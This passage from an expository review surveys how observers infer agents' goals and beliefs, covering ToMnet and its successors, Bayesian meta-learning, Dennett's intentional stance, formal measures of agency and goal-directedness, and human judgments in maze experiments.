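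ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents, and the researchers tested it on another 120. Each set covered three species and four preferred objects, with ten agents for each combination. The researchers produced the four preferences by swapping object colors in the input to the same network, so the test involved only about 30 independently trained agents.

The table shows ToMnet's average penalties on the held-out agents with different parts of the network in place. Lower is better.

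| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects taken | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, but embeddings shuffled between cases | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

A penalty of 0.73 for the next action means that ToMnet typically gave the agent's actual action a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the prediction net alone. Past behavior was especially useful for predicting which object an agent would take. With shuffled embeddings, ToMnet did worse than an observer that gave all five actions equal probability, which would have a penalty of 1.61, so its predictions clearly depended on what it had seen of the particular agent.

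At first the researchers could not see any structure in the character embeddings. After they penalized the amount of information an embedding carried, separate dimensions came to represent an agent's species and its preferred object. The embeddings also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

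### False beliefs

The researchers built a version of the Sally-Anne test to see whether ToMnet could predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs. When an agent reached the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5 × 5 view noticed the swap only if it happened within two squares of the agent. Otherwise, the agent carried on as if nothing had moved.

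In the test, the researchers steered an agent past its preferred object and on to the subgoal. If a swap moved the object within the agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back toward the old location. If the swap happened out of view, the agent was as likely to turn back as before. ToMnet predicted this difference, even though its input included every swap, including those the agent missed. However, it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents somewhat. The same pattern appeared in randomly generated mazes. When ToMnet trained on agents with different fields of view, it learned to infer from past behavior how far each could see.

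ToMnet's predictions were much the same when it had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this their most surprising result. They conclude that an observer can learn that agents act on their own beliefs about the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it. They do not credit ToMnet's architecture, which is quite simple. Their conclusion seems plausible, since the training episodes would have included many agents that walked past an object they wanted because they couldn't see it.

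It is less clear that ToMnet represents beliefs, because a simple rule predicts the agents' behavior nearly as well, as with the original Sally-Anne test. The rule is that agents return to where they last saw the object unless something changes close to them.

In the last experiment, ToMnet had to predict beliefs directly. The researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, giving a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would report more false beliefs.

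ToMnet learned to predict agents' beliefs from the agents' own reports of them, which an observer would rarely have. These reports were a separate output of the agent's network and did not influence its actions, so ToMnet could predict a report correctly without correctly explaining why the agent moved. The researchers doubt that the method would scale to real settings, where others seldom reveal their beliefs and there are too many things to have beliefs about. They also note that all their experiments used gridworlds in which the observer could always see everything. ToMnet never had to distinguish animate things from inanimate ones, which they leave to future work.

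### Why reducing prediction error leads to Bayesian inference

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network trained only to predict can end up approximating Bayesian inference. ToMnet's near-optimal predictions of random agents are an example of this general result.

Suppose that training repeatedly picks a generating process θ with probability *P*(θ), and that this process produces a sequence τ, such as the moves of one agent. The network gives the sequence a probability π(τ) and pays a penalty of −log π(τ). Its average penalty is

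$$-\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)\log \pi(\tau) = -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The penalty depends on the sequence but not directly on θ, which the network never sees. The right-hand side is smallest when π(τ) equals *P*(τ) for every sequence, that is, when the network's probabilities match how often each sequence comes up across all the processes. Once the network has seen part of a sequence, the best prediction for the next item is then

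$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

With goals in place of θ, this is the weighted average that an inverse planner uses to predict an agent's next action.

The agent in the corridor shows how this can happen without explicit use of Bayes' rule. Suppose a network trains on recordings of many such agents, half of which want A and half B, all with β = 1. Among the agents that step left first, 79% take another step left. The network reduces its penalty by learning this frequency, which matches the probability of 0.79 that inverse planning gives. The frequency already reflects the Bayesian calculation, because agents that want A are overrepresented among those that step left first.

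But suppose the goals then swap places. Inverse planning now assigns a probability of 0.79 to a step right. A network will learn the same answer if its training included enough swaps like this. If it included none, the training penalty didn't depend on the network's answer to this case, so its prediction depends on how it happens to generalize.

To predict well at every step, a network has to store the information from the sequence so far that affects the next prediction. For a coin of unknown bias, that is the number of heads and tails. If all biases are equally likely, the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a small network with a memory to predict such tosses. Its memory states formed a grid much like that of an ideal predictor. Each point in the ideal grid stands for a pair of counts, so heads followed by tails leads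 to the same point as tails followed by heads.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 problems with known optimal solutions. In ten, a network predicted draws from distributions such as biased coins or bell curves. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian observers, and separate training runs converged on the same behavior.

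The researchers then trained a second network to translate the memory states of the first into those of an ideal observer, and found that the translated states gave nearly the same outputs. Translating in the other direction did not always work. The networks seemed to keep details that an ideal observer discards, such as the order of the tosses. The close match in outputs is stronger evidence than successful translation of the states alone, which often worked about as well on untrained networks, whose memory probably just kept a trace of every input.

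All of this requires a network that can represent the optimal predictor and training that fully converges, conditions restated in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). Mikulik and colleagues warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complex problems, where the optimal solution is usually unknown and nobody can check the network against it. Ortega and colleagues add that the number of histories a network must distinguish can grow exponentially with their length.

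The result also applies only to the task distribution, the probabilities with which tasks come up in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained in this way treat a new situation as if they knew how uncertain it was. This is true of a ToMnet trained on only one species of random agent. It cannot detect when an agent is of an unfamiliar kind.

### Prediction without a reward function

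A network that meets all these conditions may still lack a model of goals. The theory concerns a network's outputs, and many different internal calculations can produce the same outputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that nothing requires ToMnet to infer an agent's reward function.

In the experiment with planners, information about goals was easy to find in ToMnet's character embedding. When the embedding was limited to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close together, even if ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action. This could mean that ToMnet represents what each agent wants, or just which object the agent tends to approach. The two are hard to tell apart when every agent wants one object and goes straight to it.

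ToMnet's approach also works for things that have no goals. The random agents were one example, and simulated cars are another. *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018) adapted the design to predict how 54 of them would move in response to throttle, brakes and steering. After training on 42 of the cars, the network had an average squared error of 0.004 on those and 0.008 on the other 12, for quantities that ranged up to about 60. Its embeddings grouped the SUVs together, probably because they are heavy. The network had learned a prior over cars and a way to characterize a new one quickly, as ToMnet does with agents, but a car's mass isn't a goal. Accurate predictions of individuals from a learned embedding are therefore not evidence of goal attribution.

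Another objection is that ToMnet needs far more data than people do. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculation by Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the psychologists behind the naïve utility calculus, that ToMnet took 32 million training samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant would need 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day to see that many by the same age. The 32 million figure matches ToMnet's training settings, which were two million batches of 16. This is a strong objection to ToMnet as an account of how infants learn from scratch, but a weaker objection to the claim that an observer can learn its prior at all. Once ToMnet has learned that prior, a single path can be enough for it to predict a new agent.

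### Successors to ToMnet

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later changed this in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*. They use the embedding to generate some of the prediction net's weights, so their observer, Trait-ToM, in effect builds a different predictor for each agent. The idea is that a character trait should affect how a person responds to a situation, not just add another fact about the situation.

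Trait-ToM was tested on agents that had to find a key and a door of their favorite color. The 32 types of agent combined four colors, four fields of view and two ways of searching. Agents searched either by wandering at random or by guessing where the object was and going to check. At each step, the observer had to infer whether an agent was trying to find something, go to it or pick it up. The table shows how often the observer was right.

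| Order of training | Random searchers: ToMnet | Random searchers: Trait-ToM | Guessing searchers: ToMnet | Guessing searchers: Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 88% | 91% | 76% | 82% |
| One type at a time, guessing searchers first | 53% | 56% | 53% | 56% |
| One type at a time, random searchers first | 37% | 47% | 47% | 55% |

Trait-ToM did better in every case, but the order of training mattered more than the observer's design. Both observers did much worse when trained on one type of agent at a time, without returning to earlier types. The Bayesian argument assumes that training keeps sampling from the whole range of agents. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people often don't meet others this way.

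Trait-ToM's generated weights clustered by search strategy and field of view, although neither was among its training labels. It was slightly better than ToMnet at predicting how agents would react when two doors had been swapped. In another test, an assistant that used either observer's predictions helped mistaken agents reach their goals more often than they did alone, and Trait-ToM's predictions helped more than ToMnet's.

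The agents in this study supplied labels for their own goals throughout the observer's training, and such labels remain common. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a similar network predicts a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The researchers define the list of intentions in advance and the game supplies the correct answers, so the network learns to recognize goals that someone else has already identified.

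*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) presents preliminary evidence that a network trained only on questions about what one character believes can also answer questions about what one character thinks another believes.

*HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) moved from small grids to a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations. The researchers simulated 100 walkers, each with its own favorite destinations, that always took the shortest path. HiVAE processes part of a walk through three layers, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, and gives a probability for every location on the map. The researchers used the Brier score, which is 0 for a confident correct answer, 2 for a confident wrong one and about 1 for an observer that gives every location the same probability.

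With a quarter of the walk visible, HiVAE scored 0.10, ToMnet 0.86 and a Bayesian observer 0.96 (lower is better). With 95% visible, the scores were 0.10, 0.72 and 0.42. HiVAE's lead is large, but its score barely improves as the walker approaches the destination, which is strange, and the paper does not explain why. The Bayesian observer's results are also puzzling. It doesn't learn the walkers' preferences, so the researchers expected it to be unaffected when these changed, but its score near the end of the walk got worse by 0.84.

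Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in HiVAE makes its layers correspond to actual beliefs, desires or intentions. The layers improve prediction, and their names come from the theory that inspired the design. The simulated walkers were also a poor test of beliefs, because they always knew the way. The researchers propose extra training objectives to give the layers their intended meanings, such as one that makes the "desire" layer similar for walks to the same destination.

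Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that the field has built partial models without first defining what it is trying to build. The proposed definition has two levels:

$$f: \text{classes of agents} \to \text{models}, \qquad m: \text{environments} \to \text{insights}$$

A machine theory of mind is a process that learns to assign a model to each agent or class of agents. The model takes a description of the environment and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, emotional state or most likely next decision. ToMnet fits this definition quite well. Its character net produces an embedding that turns the prediction net into a model of one agent, and the insights are the predicted actions, objects and beliefs.

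Cuzzolin adds eight principles, and ToMnet does not meet several of them. For example, a system with a theory of mind should keep learning throughout its life, initially assume that others think as it does, learn from interaction as well as observation, and seek evidence when it is uncertain. ToMnet's weights are fixed after training, and it only observes. Cuzzolin also considers training on true mental states unrealistic, an objection that applies to the supervised belief reports and the intention labels.

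The definition covers both inverse planners and learned observers. But a prediction of the next decision qualifies as an insight, so an observer could satisfy the definition without representing any goals. The definition also takes a set of agents as given, with no criterion for what makes something an agent. If someone included the simulated cars in that set, the network that predicts their movements would fit the definition too.

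## The view that an agent is whatever a goal-based description predicts best

Inverse planning assumes someone has already decided that there is an agent to watch. Baker and colleagues made that decision for their participants. They only sketched a model of an observer who could make it alone, a hierarchical Bayesian model with two levels. The upper level compares kinds of cause, such as an agent with intentions, a living thing without them, or an inanimate object. The lower level compares specific explanations of each kind, such as one goal with another.

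Building this observer requires a model of things that have no goals and a fair way to compare it with a model of things that do. It also requires some idea of what would make the observer's verdict correct. Dennett's answer is that successful prediction makes it correct, and that there is nothing further to find out.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance fails and only the physical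 stance works.

The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the agent will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. This is forward planning, from assumed goals to actions. Inverse planning also corrects the assumed goals when the observed actions don't fit them.

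The strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on chess computers and, to a small extent, on clams and thermostats. Dennett claims, controversially, that being a "true believer" is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously".

One objection to this view is that it makes everything an agent. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. If we treat it as rational and suppose that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because this prediction gives us nothing new. We already knew that it would stay put, and we made up its beliefs and desires to match.

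Robert Nozick also objected that agency would then depend on how clever the observer is. Martians with perfect physics could predict every human movement from particles alone, so to them we would be no more agents than thermostats are. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Only the intentional stance shows what these movements have in common.

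Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear a Mrs. Gardner on the phone with someone who will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

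### Devices against goal-seekers

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs without a goal, while an agent description combines a goal with a method of planning.

Three of their examples show how the comparison should come out. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very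 short, so a goal can be the better description even of something that only reacts.

The observer gives a prior weight *w* to every device *d* and every goal *u* it considers, then averages the probability of the observed actions within each class:

$$M_{\text{device}} = \sum_d w_d\,P(\text{actions} \mid d), \qquad M_{\text{agent}} = \sum_u w_u\,P(\text{actions} \mid u)$$

If it starts with even odds on the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

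$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

Because these are averages, one rule that fits perfectly doesn't help a class that also contains billions of rules that don't fit. Averaging also stops an observer from explaining every wobble in a path by a new subgoal.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld where an experimenter could steer a triangle among walls and four colored balloons. The possible devices react only to the type of cell in front of them and to their own last move, so there are 24 situations. The observer learns what a device does in each situation, starting with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four moves. If the device makes the same move on its first six visits to a situation, the observer gives that move a probability of 7/10 on the seventh.

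Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It plans the best route but makes mistakes at some unknown rate, and the observer averages over all possible rates. Like β, this error rate controls how closely the agent follows the best route, but serious mistakes are no less likely than minor ones.

The table gives the negative log-likelihood of five paths under each class, where lower is better. A score lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favor of that class by about 2.7.

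| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favors an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favors an agent even more strongly, although it wastes 30 steps, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

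In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned toward another before arriving. An observer that allowed goals to change scored this path at 30.3 for an agent and 64.5 for a device, where lower is better. With a fixed goal, the agent score was 92.1, so the observer would have classified the triangle as a device. Whether something looks like an agent therefore depends on the kinds of goals the observer considers.

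This also weakens two of the results in the table. The agent score for going in circles is worse than the 34.7 that an observer would get by guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, probably because none of the four permitted goals involves going in circles. Avoiding walls was not a permitted goal either, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-follower wants to do this. An observer with a longer list of goals might have found the wall-follower more like an agent.

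The method also cannot conclude that a path is just noise, because it assumes that everything is either a device or an agent. For the random path, the observer favors a device by about 12 to 1, even though assigning equal probability to every option would score 138.6, which is better than either class.

### Why not consider every program?

An observer could consider every device that a computer program can describe, instead of hand-picking a list. Solomonoff's universal prior does this and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option but point out that it makes the contrast they want to draw less clear.

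The trouble is that a program containing a planner and a goal behaves exactly like the agent with that goal, yet it still counts as a device because it is a rule from inputs to outputs. If the planner takes up *c* bits, the device class always gives the behavior at least 2^−c times the probability that the agent class does. The odds in favor of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the agent pursues its goal. With a 20-bit planner, the limit would be about a million to one. This limit depends on how briefly the programming language can express a planner, not on the system under observation.

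Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for their running time. This puts a device that contains a planner at a disadvantage, because planning is slow. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, which creates the opposite problem that almost everything could start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. This correction is rather arbitrary, and their experiments did not test it.

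"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" defines agency relative to an observer, whose prior may reflect the observer's own knowledge and computing power. This makes agency less objective than Dennett's Martian example seems to require. Once the prior is fixed, the probability that something is an agent can be calculated, but two observers with different priors can disagree.

### An agent or a habit

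The corridor with goal A at its left end and goal B at its right shows what kind of evidence can settle the matter. Suppose an observer sees five steps to the left. They could come from an agent with β = 1 that is equally likely to want A or B. They could also come from a habit, meaning a device that steps left with some fixed probability *p* wherever the goals are. If every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand, the probabilities of the five steps are

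$$P(\text{5 left} \mid \text{agent}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.881^5 + 0.119^5\right) \approx 0.265, \qquad P(\text{5 left} \mid \text{habit}) = \int_0^1 p^5\,dp = \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.167$$

This favors an agent by only 1.6 to 1. With more steps to the left, the ratio peaks at about 1.65 after seven steps and then declines. After 18 steps it favors the habit, because an agent with β = 1 would probably have slipped by then. If the observer averages over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, *n* steps to the left have a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) under both explanations, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every *n*.

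Now suppose that the goals swap ends after the first five steps.

| What the observer sees | Probability if an agent | Probability if a habit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps left, no swap | 0.141 | 0.091 | 1.5 to 1 for an agent |
| Five left, swap, five right | 0.141 | 0.00036 | 390 to 1 for an agent |
| Five left, swap, five more left | 0.000013 | 0.091 | 7,100 to 1 for a habit |

After the swap, an agent is as likely to take five steps to the right as it would have been to take five more to the left without the swap. A system acting from habit would almost never change direction at that moment. To distinguish purpose from habit, an observer needs to see the same system in changed circumstances rather than more of the same behavior.

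The comparison so far is slightly biased against devices, because this habit ignores the goals completely. A more sophisticated device could have a separate habit for each layout of the goals. It would give the five left steps and the five right steps a probability of 1/6 each, or 1/36 in total, and the ratio in favor of an agent would drop from 390 to 5. If the observer then sees the system take five steps toward A in each of several new layouts, each one multiplies the ratio by about 3.2, because the device needs a new habit for every layout while a single goal covers them all. After five layouts in total, the ratio is about 160 to 1.

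Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes the same point about animals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensations. Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to these behaviors but absent from the rest of what the animal does. The goal of finding food unites them. By this test, we have little reason to attribute a goal to a thermostat, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

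Dennett points out that the control mechanism of an ordinary thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its states are about heat. He then imagines engineers giving the thermostat eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. It could now respond sensibly to many changes in its surroundings, but it could no longer control a train. As its behavior becomes more versatile, fewer descriptions of what it believes and wants will fit.

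### Measuring how goal-directed behavior is

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a related question, which is how much a given goal helps to predict what a system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the predictions of a goal-based model with random guessing. For a system with policy π in an MDP, and a utility function *U* that represents the proposed goal, it is

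$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π_β is a softmax agent that pursues *U* with rationality parameter β, and |*A*| is the number of available actions. The calculation uses the β whose agent best predicts the system's actions. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, under which the observer assumes no more than necessary. A softmax agent's policy is the most random of all policies that achieve a given average utility.

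In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either one. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax agent gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's MEG for getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

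A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and scores zero under the formula. But if the cheese were always on the left, the same habit would score 0.69. MEG can distinguish a goal from a habit only if the circumstances vary enough, because it compares the goal with chance and not with a class of devices. MacDermott and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would continue to predict behavior after the circumstances change. They leave a measure based on this idea to future work.

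Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, and the score is always zero for an outcome the system can't influence. Surprisingly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because β can be negative. The researchers defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a given level of success or failure is an accident.

If the goal is unknown, the calculation can search through many utility functions and report the highest score. The researchers tried both versions in a small gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region, the optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell, since it became easier to do well by accident. The version that searched for a goal still gave a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region, and a utility function that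 rewarded only those squares predicted its route very well.

The goal that best predicted the agent's behavior was therefore narrower than the reward its policy was optimal for. Someone who defines an agent's goal as whatever best predicts its behavior has to accept the narrower goal, at least until something blocks the nearest squares and the agent heads for another part of the region.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a similar result about time. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, then it is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. An agent with plans for next week will therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow. An observer can measure goal-directedness toward tomorrow's outcome without waiting a week, but a high score does not show which of the two outcomes the agent ultimately cares about.

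The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers examine. They could miss a goal completely by leaving out the relevant variable. Conversely, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

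### Every system fits some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study "as-if" agency: when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one. An interpretation in their framework consists of an imagined environment and a signal for success. The environment represents what the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behavior gives the system the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

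They show that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, which may be trivial. For example, any behavior is optimal in an environment where success is certain. They also prove a stronger result for systems that never act at random, which is that some interpretation always makes the system's behavior the only optimal one. The observer can suppose the system believes that acting any other way, even once, would end all hope of success.

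McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It challenges attempts to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior, and they cite the work of Orseau and colleagues as an example. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether such attempts could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem is about which interpretations are possible, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare how probable they are. The belief that any deviation would be fatal is much like the lectern's desire to stay put. An observer can write it down only after learning everything the system does, so it predicts nothing new, and it is at least as long as a description of the device. Any prior that favors short descriptions will give it very little weight. McGregor and colleagues more or less concede this, saying that their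 framework cannot yet rank interpretations, that this one would rarely be useful, and that the limits on real agents' memory and computation may provide a way to choose. Their theorem does rule out a behavioral test of agency that makes no assumptions about which goals are plausible.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. It argues that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and dismissing that goal as meaningless requires a further principle. The paper suggests that predictive power, as in Dennett's account, might be such a principle.

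Another option is to look inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs, rather than which stance best predicts its behavior. Whenever the machine receives an input, its new state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old one. Its actions must also be the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs. The test is demanding because it requires full knowledge of the machine's workings and excludes anything that updates its beliefs only approximately. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation, so in their account, too, agency depends partly on how the system is interpreted.

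### Whether behavior is enough

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behavior alone cannot establish agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so results are a poor guide to ability. Systems that work quite differently inside can also behave the same way. If behavior is the only test, they say, anything that imitates an agent well enough will count as one.

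The poker example is not a strong argument against using behavior. An observer who saw the player over many hands, with good cards and bad, would recognize the skill, just as the swap reveals the goal in the corridor. The argument about imitation is harder to answer. Kagan and colleagues propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it processes information. Thermostats fail this test, and AlphaGo's policy network apparently would too once training ended, although Orseau and colleagues use that network as a clear case of something best described by a goal.

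The disagreement is partly about what the word "agent" is for. Assuming that the network is trying to win helps predict its next move, however it works inside. Kagan and colleagues worry that people will assign moral responsibility or moral status to systems that merely imitate agents, and good predictions don't settle whether a system is merely imitating one. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that language models invite descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs, but holds that such descriptions establish at most as-if agency.

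Defenders of the intentional stance reply that the same reasoning would count against people. Dennett points out that a human being consists only of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. List (2025) adds in *Can AI systems have free will?* that economics, history and the law explain what people do by treating them as agents who make choices. Without such explanations, these fields would have to describe people the way physicists describe air molecules. If the success of these explanations is a good reason to regard people as agents, similar success in explaining a machine should count as well.

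List doesn't fully accept Dennett's view, because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. Kagan and colleagues object to frame-dependence on the same grounds. List treats the usefulness of a goal-based explanation as evidence that a system really is an agent, not as the definition of being one. This version is easier to defend against the imitation objection, since evidence can be misleading and facts about a system's internal workings might outweigh it. But it gives up Dennett's simple account of what makes it correct to call a system an agent.

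The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that AI safety researchers stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents" and ask instead how much sense it will make to describe them that way.

Dennett accepts that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires might predict someone's behavior equally well. In that case, he says, there is no further fact about which set the person really has. He considers this possibility important in theory but negligible in practice for people, because their behavior is complex enough to rule out nearly all rival interpretations. A dot moving through a maze behaves much more simply, so many more interpretations fit what it does.

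## Do people infer goals by inverting planning or by reading cues?

People who watch a dot move through a maze can easily say where it is going, even when many interpretations fit its movement. They may use inverse planning, or they may read cues that usually accompany certain goals, such as the dot's heading. Reading cues doesn't require a model of the other routes the dot could have taken. The two methods usually give the same answer, so researchers can tell which one people use only by testing cases where the answers differ.

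### Dots in mazes

Baker and colleagues included some cases of this kind in their three maze experiments of 2009. In the first, 16 people watched a dot set off toward one of three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others against it. In the second experiment, 16 people watched a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point, for 95 such points. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same dot and rated which of two routes it was more likely to take from a new starting point, a direct one or a detour through a possible subgoal.

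The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlate with people's average judgments. M1 assumes one fixed goal, M2 lets the goal change, M3 allows a subgoal, and H uses only the dot's last step. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests a model on data that were not used to fit its parameters, so extra parameters alone gave no advantage.

| What people judged | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
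|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at the moment of the pause | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

H nearly ties with M2 in the first experiment because the dot usually takes the shortest path to one goal, so its last step points the same way as the rest of its route. But suppose a gap in the wall offers a shortcut to B, and the dot goes around the end of the wall instead. At one point on this path, its latest steps fit A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. This makes sense if they reasoned that a dot heading for B would have used the gap. H doesn't take the earlier steps into account, so it gives the two goals about equal ratings. If the dot then turned toward B, people switched to B immediately, while M1 still rated A higher. M2's ratings matched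 people's in both cases. Trials like these account for all of H's largest errors.

However, H computes how the dot would get around the walls to each goal, so it is not a pure cue model. Its errors show that people take the whole path into account, but a model that did no planning would have been a better test of whether people plan.

The other two experiments show that the kind of goal people look for varies. M1 and M3 do badly on earlier goals because they attribute the whole path to one final goal. M2 and H do badly on new routes because they treat a detour as a change of goal and, unlike M3, do not predict the same detour again.

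The best-fitting value of β also differed between experiments. It was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed a more erratic agent in the second because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The fits do not depend on exact values, since a fairly wide range of settings gave nearly the same correlations.

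### Food trucks

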